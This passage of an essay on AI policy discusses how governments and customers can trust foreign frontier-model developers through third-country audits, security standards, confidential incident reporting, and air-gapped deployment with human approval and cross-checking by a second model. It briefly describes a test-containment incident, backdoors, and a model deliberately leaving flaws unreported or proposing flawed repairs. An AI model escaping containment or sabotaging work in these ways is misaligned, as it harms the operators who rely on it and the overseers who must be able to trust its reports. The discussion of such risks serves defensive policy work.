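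Chinese companies might also refuse American auditors, and American companies would certainly refuse Chinese ones. Auditors from a third country would be more acceptable to both. Japan's test of GLM-5.3 shows that a country can usefully test another country's frontier model without having one of its own. Several institutes could also run the same tests separately, because a government would find it difficult to bias all of them.

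Security standards are another kind of evidence. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for companies that hold valuable model weights. The lowest keeps out amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states. A standard for containing models during tests would have been more relevant to the Hugging Face incident. After the incident, OpenAI listed its remedies in a technical report, including stricter network protections, regular automated security tests and monitoring of the models' reasoning. NIST has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and the testing centre has an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. A government that buys a lot of software can get companies to follow a standard by making it a condition of purchase, without passing a law.

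Companies can meet a security standard and still be careless, and small developers may not be able to afford certification. A more basic objection is that these standards deal with intruders. A Chinese company could be very good at keeping intruders out and still have to hand over data to its own government. American companies could face secret demands too, though with more legal protection. So a customer that sends its data to the developer has to consider the developer's legal obligations as well as its security certificate. If the customer runs the model itself, the developer's government matters much less.

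A record of past incidents would show how a company behaves when things go wrong, but publishing accidents punishes honest companies first. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA in exchange for limited protection from penalties. AI companies could report near misses in a similar way, while still having to tell anyone outside the company whose systems their models entered. This would work less well against a company that hides accidents on purpose, unless employees could report them safely.

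Finally, customers can reduce how much they need to trust a developer. A waterworks can run a model on a computer with no internet connection, give it a copy of the pump software and have an engineer approve every change. The model then can't send the code abroad or switch off a pump. It could still deliberately leave a flaw unreported or suggest a repair that creates a new one. A second model from another country could check the work, since Chinese and American developers are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor. Both models could still miss the same flaws by accident, especially if one was trained on the other's answers.
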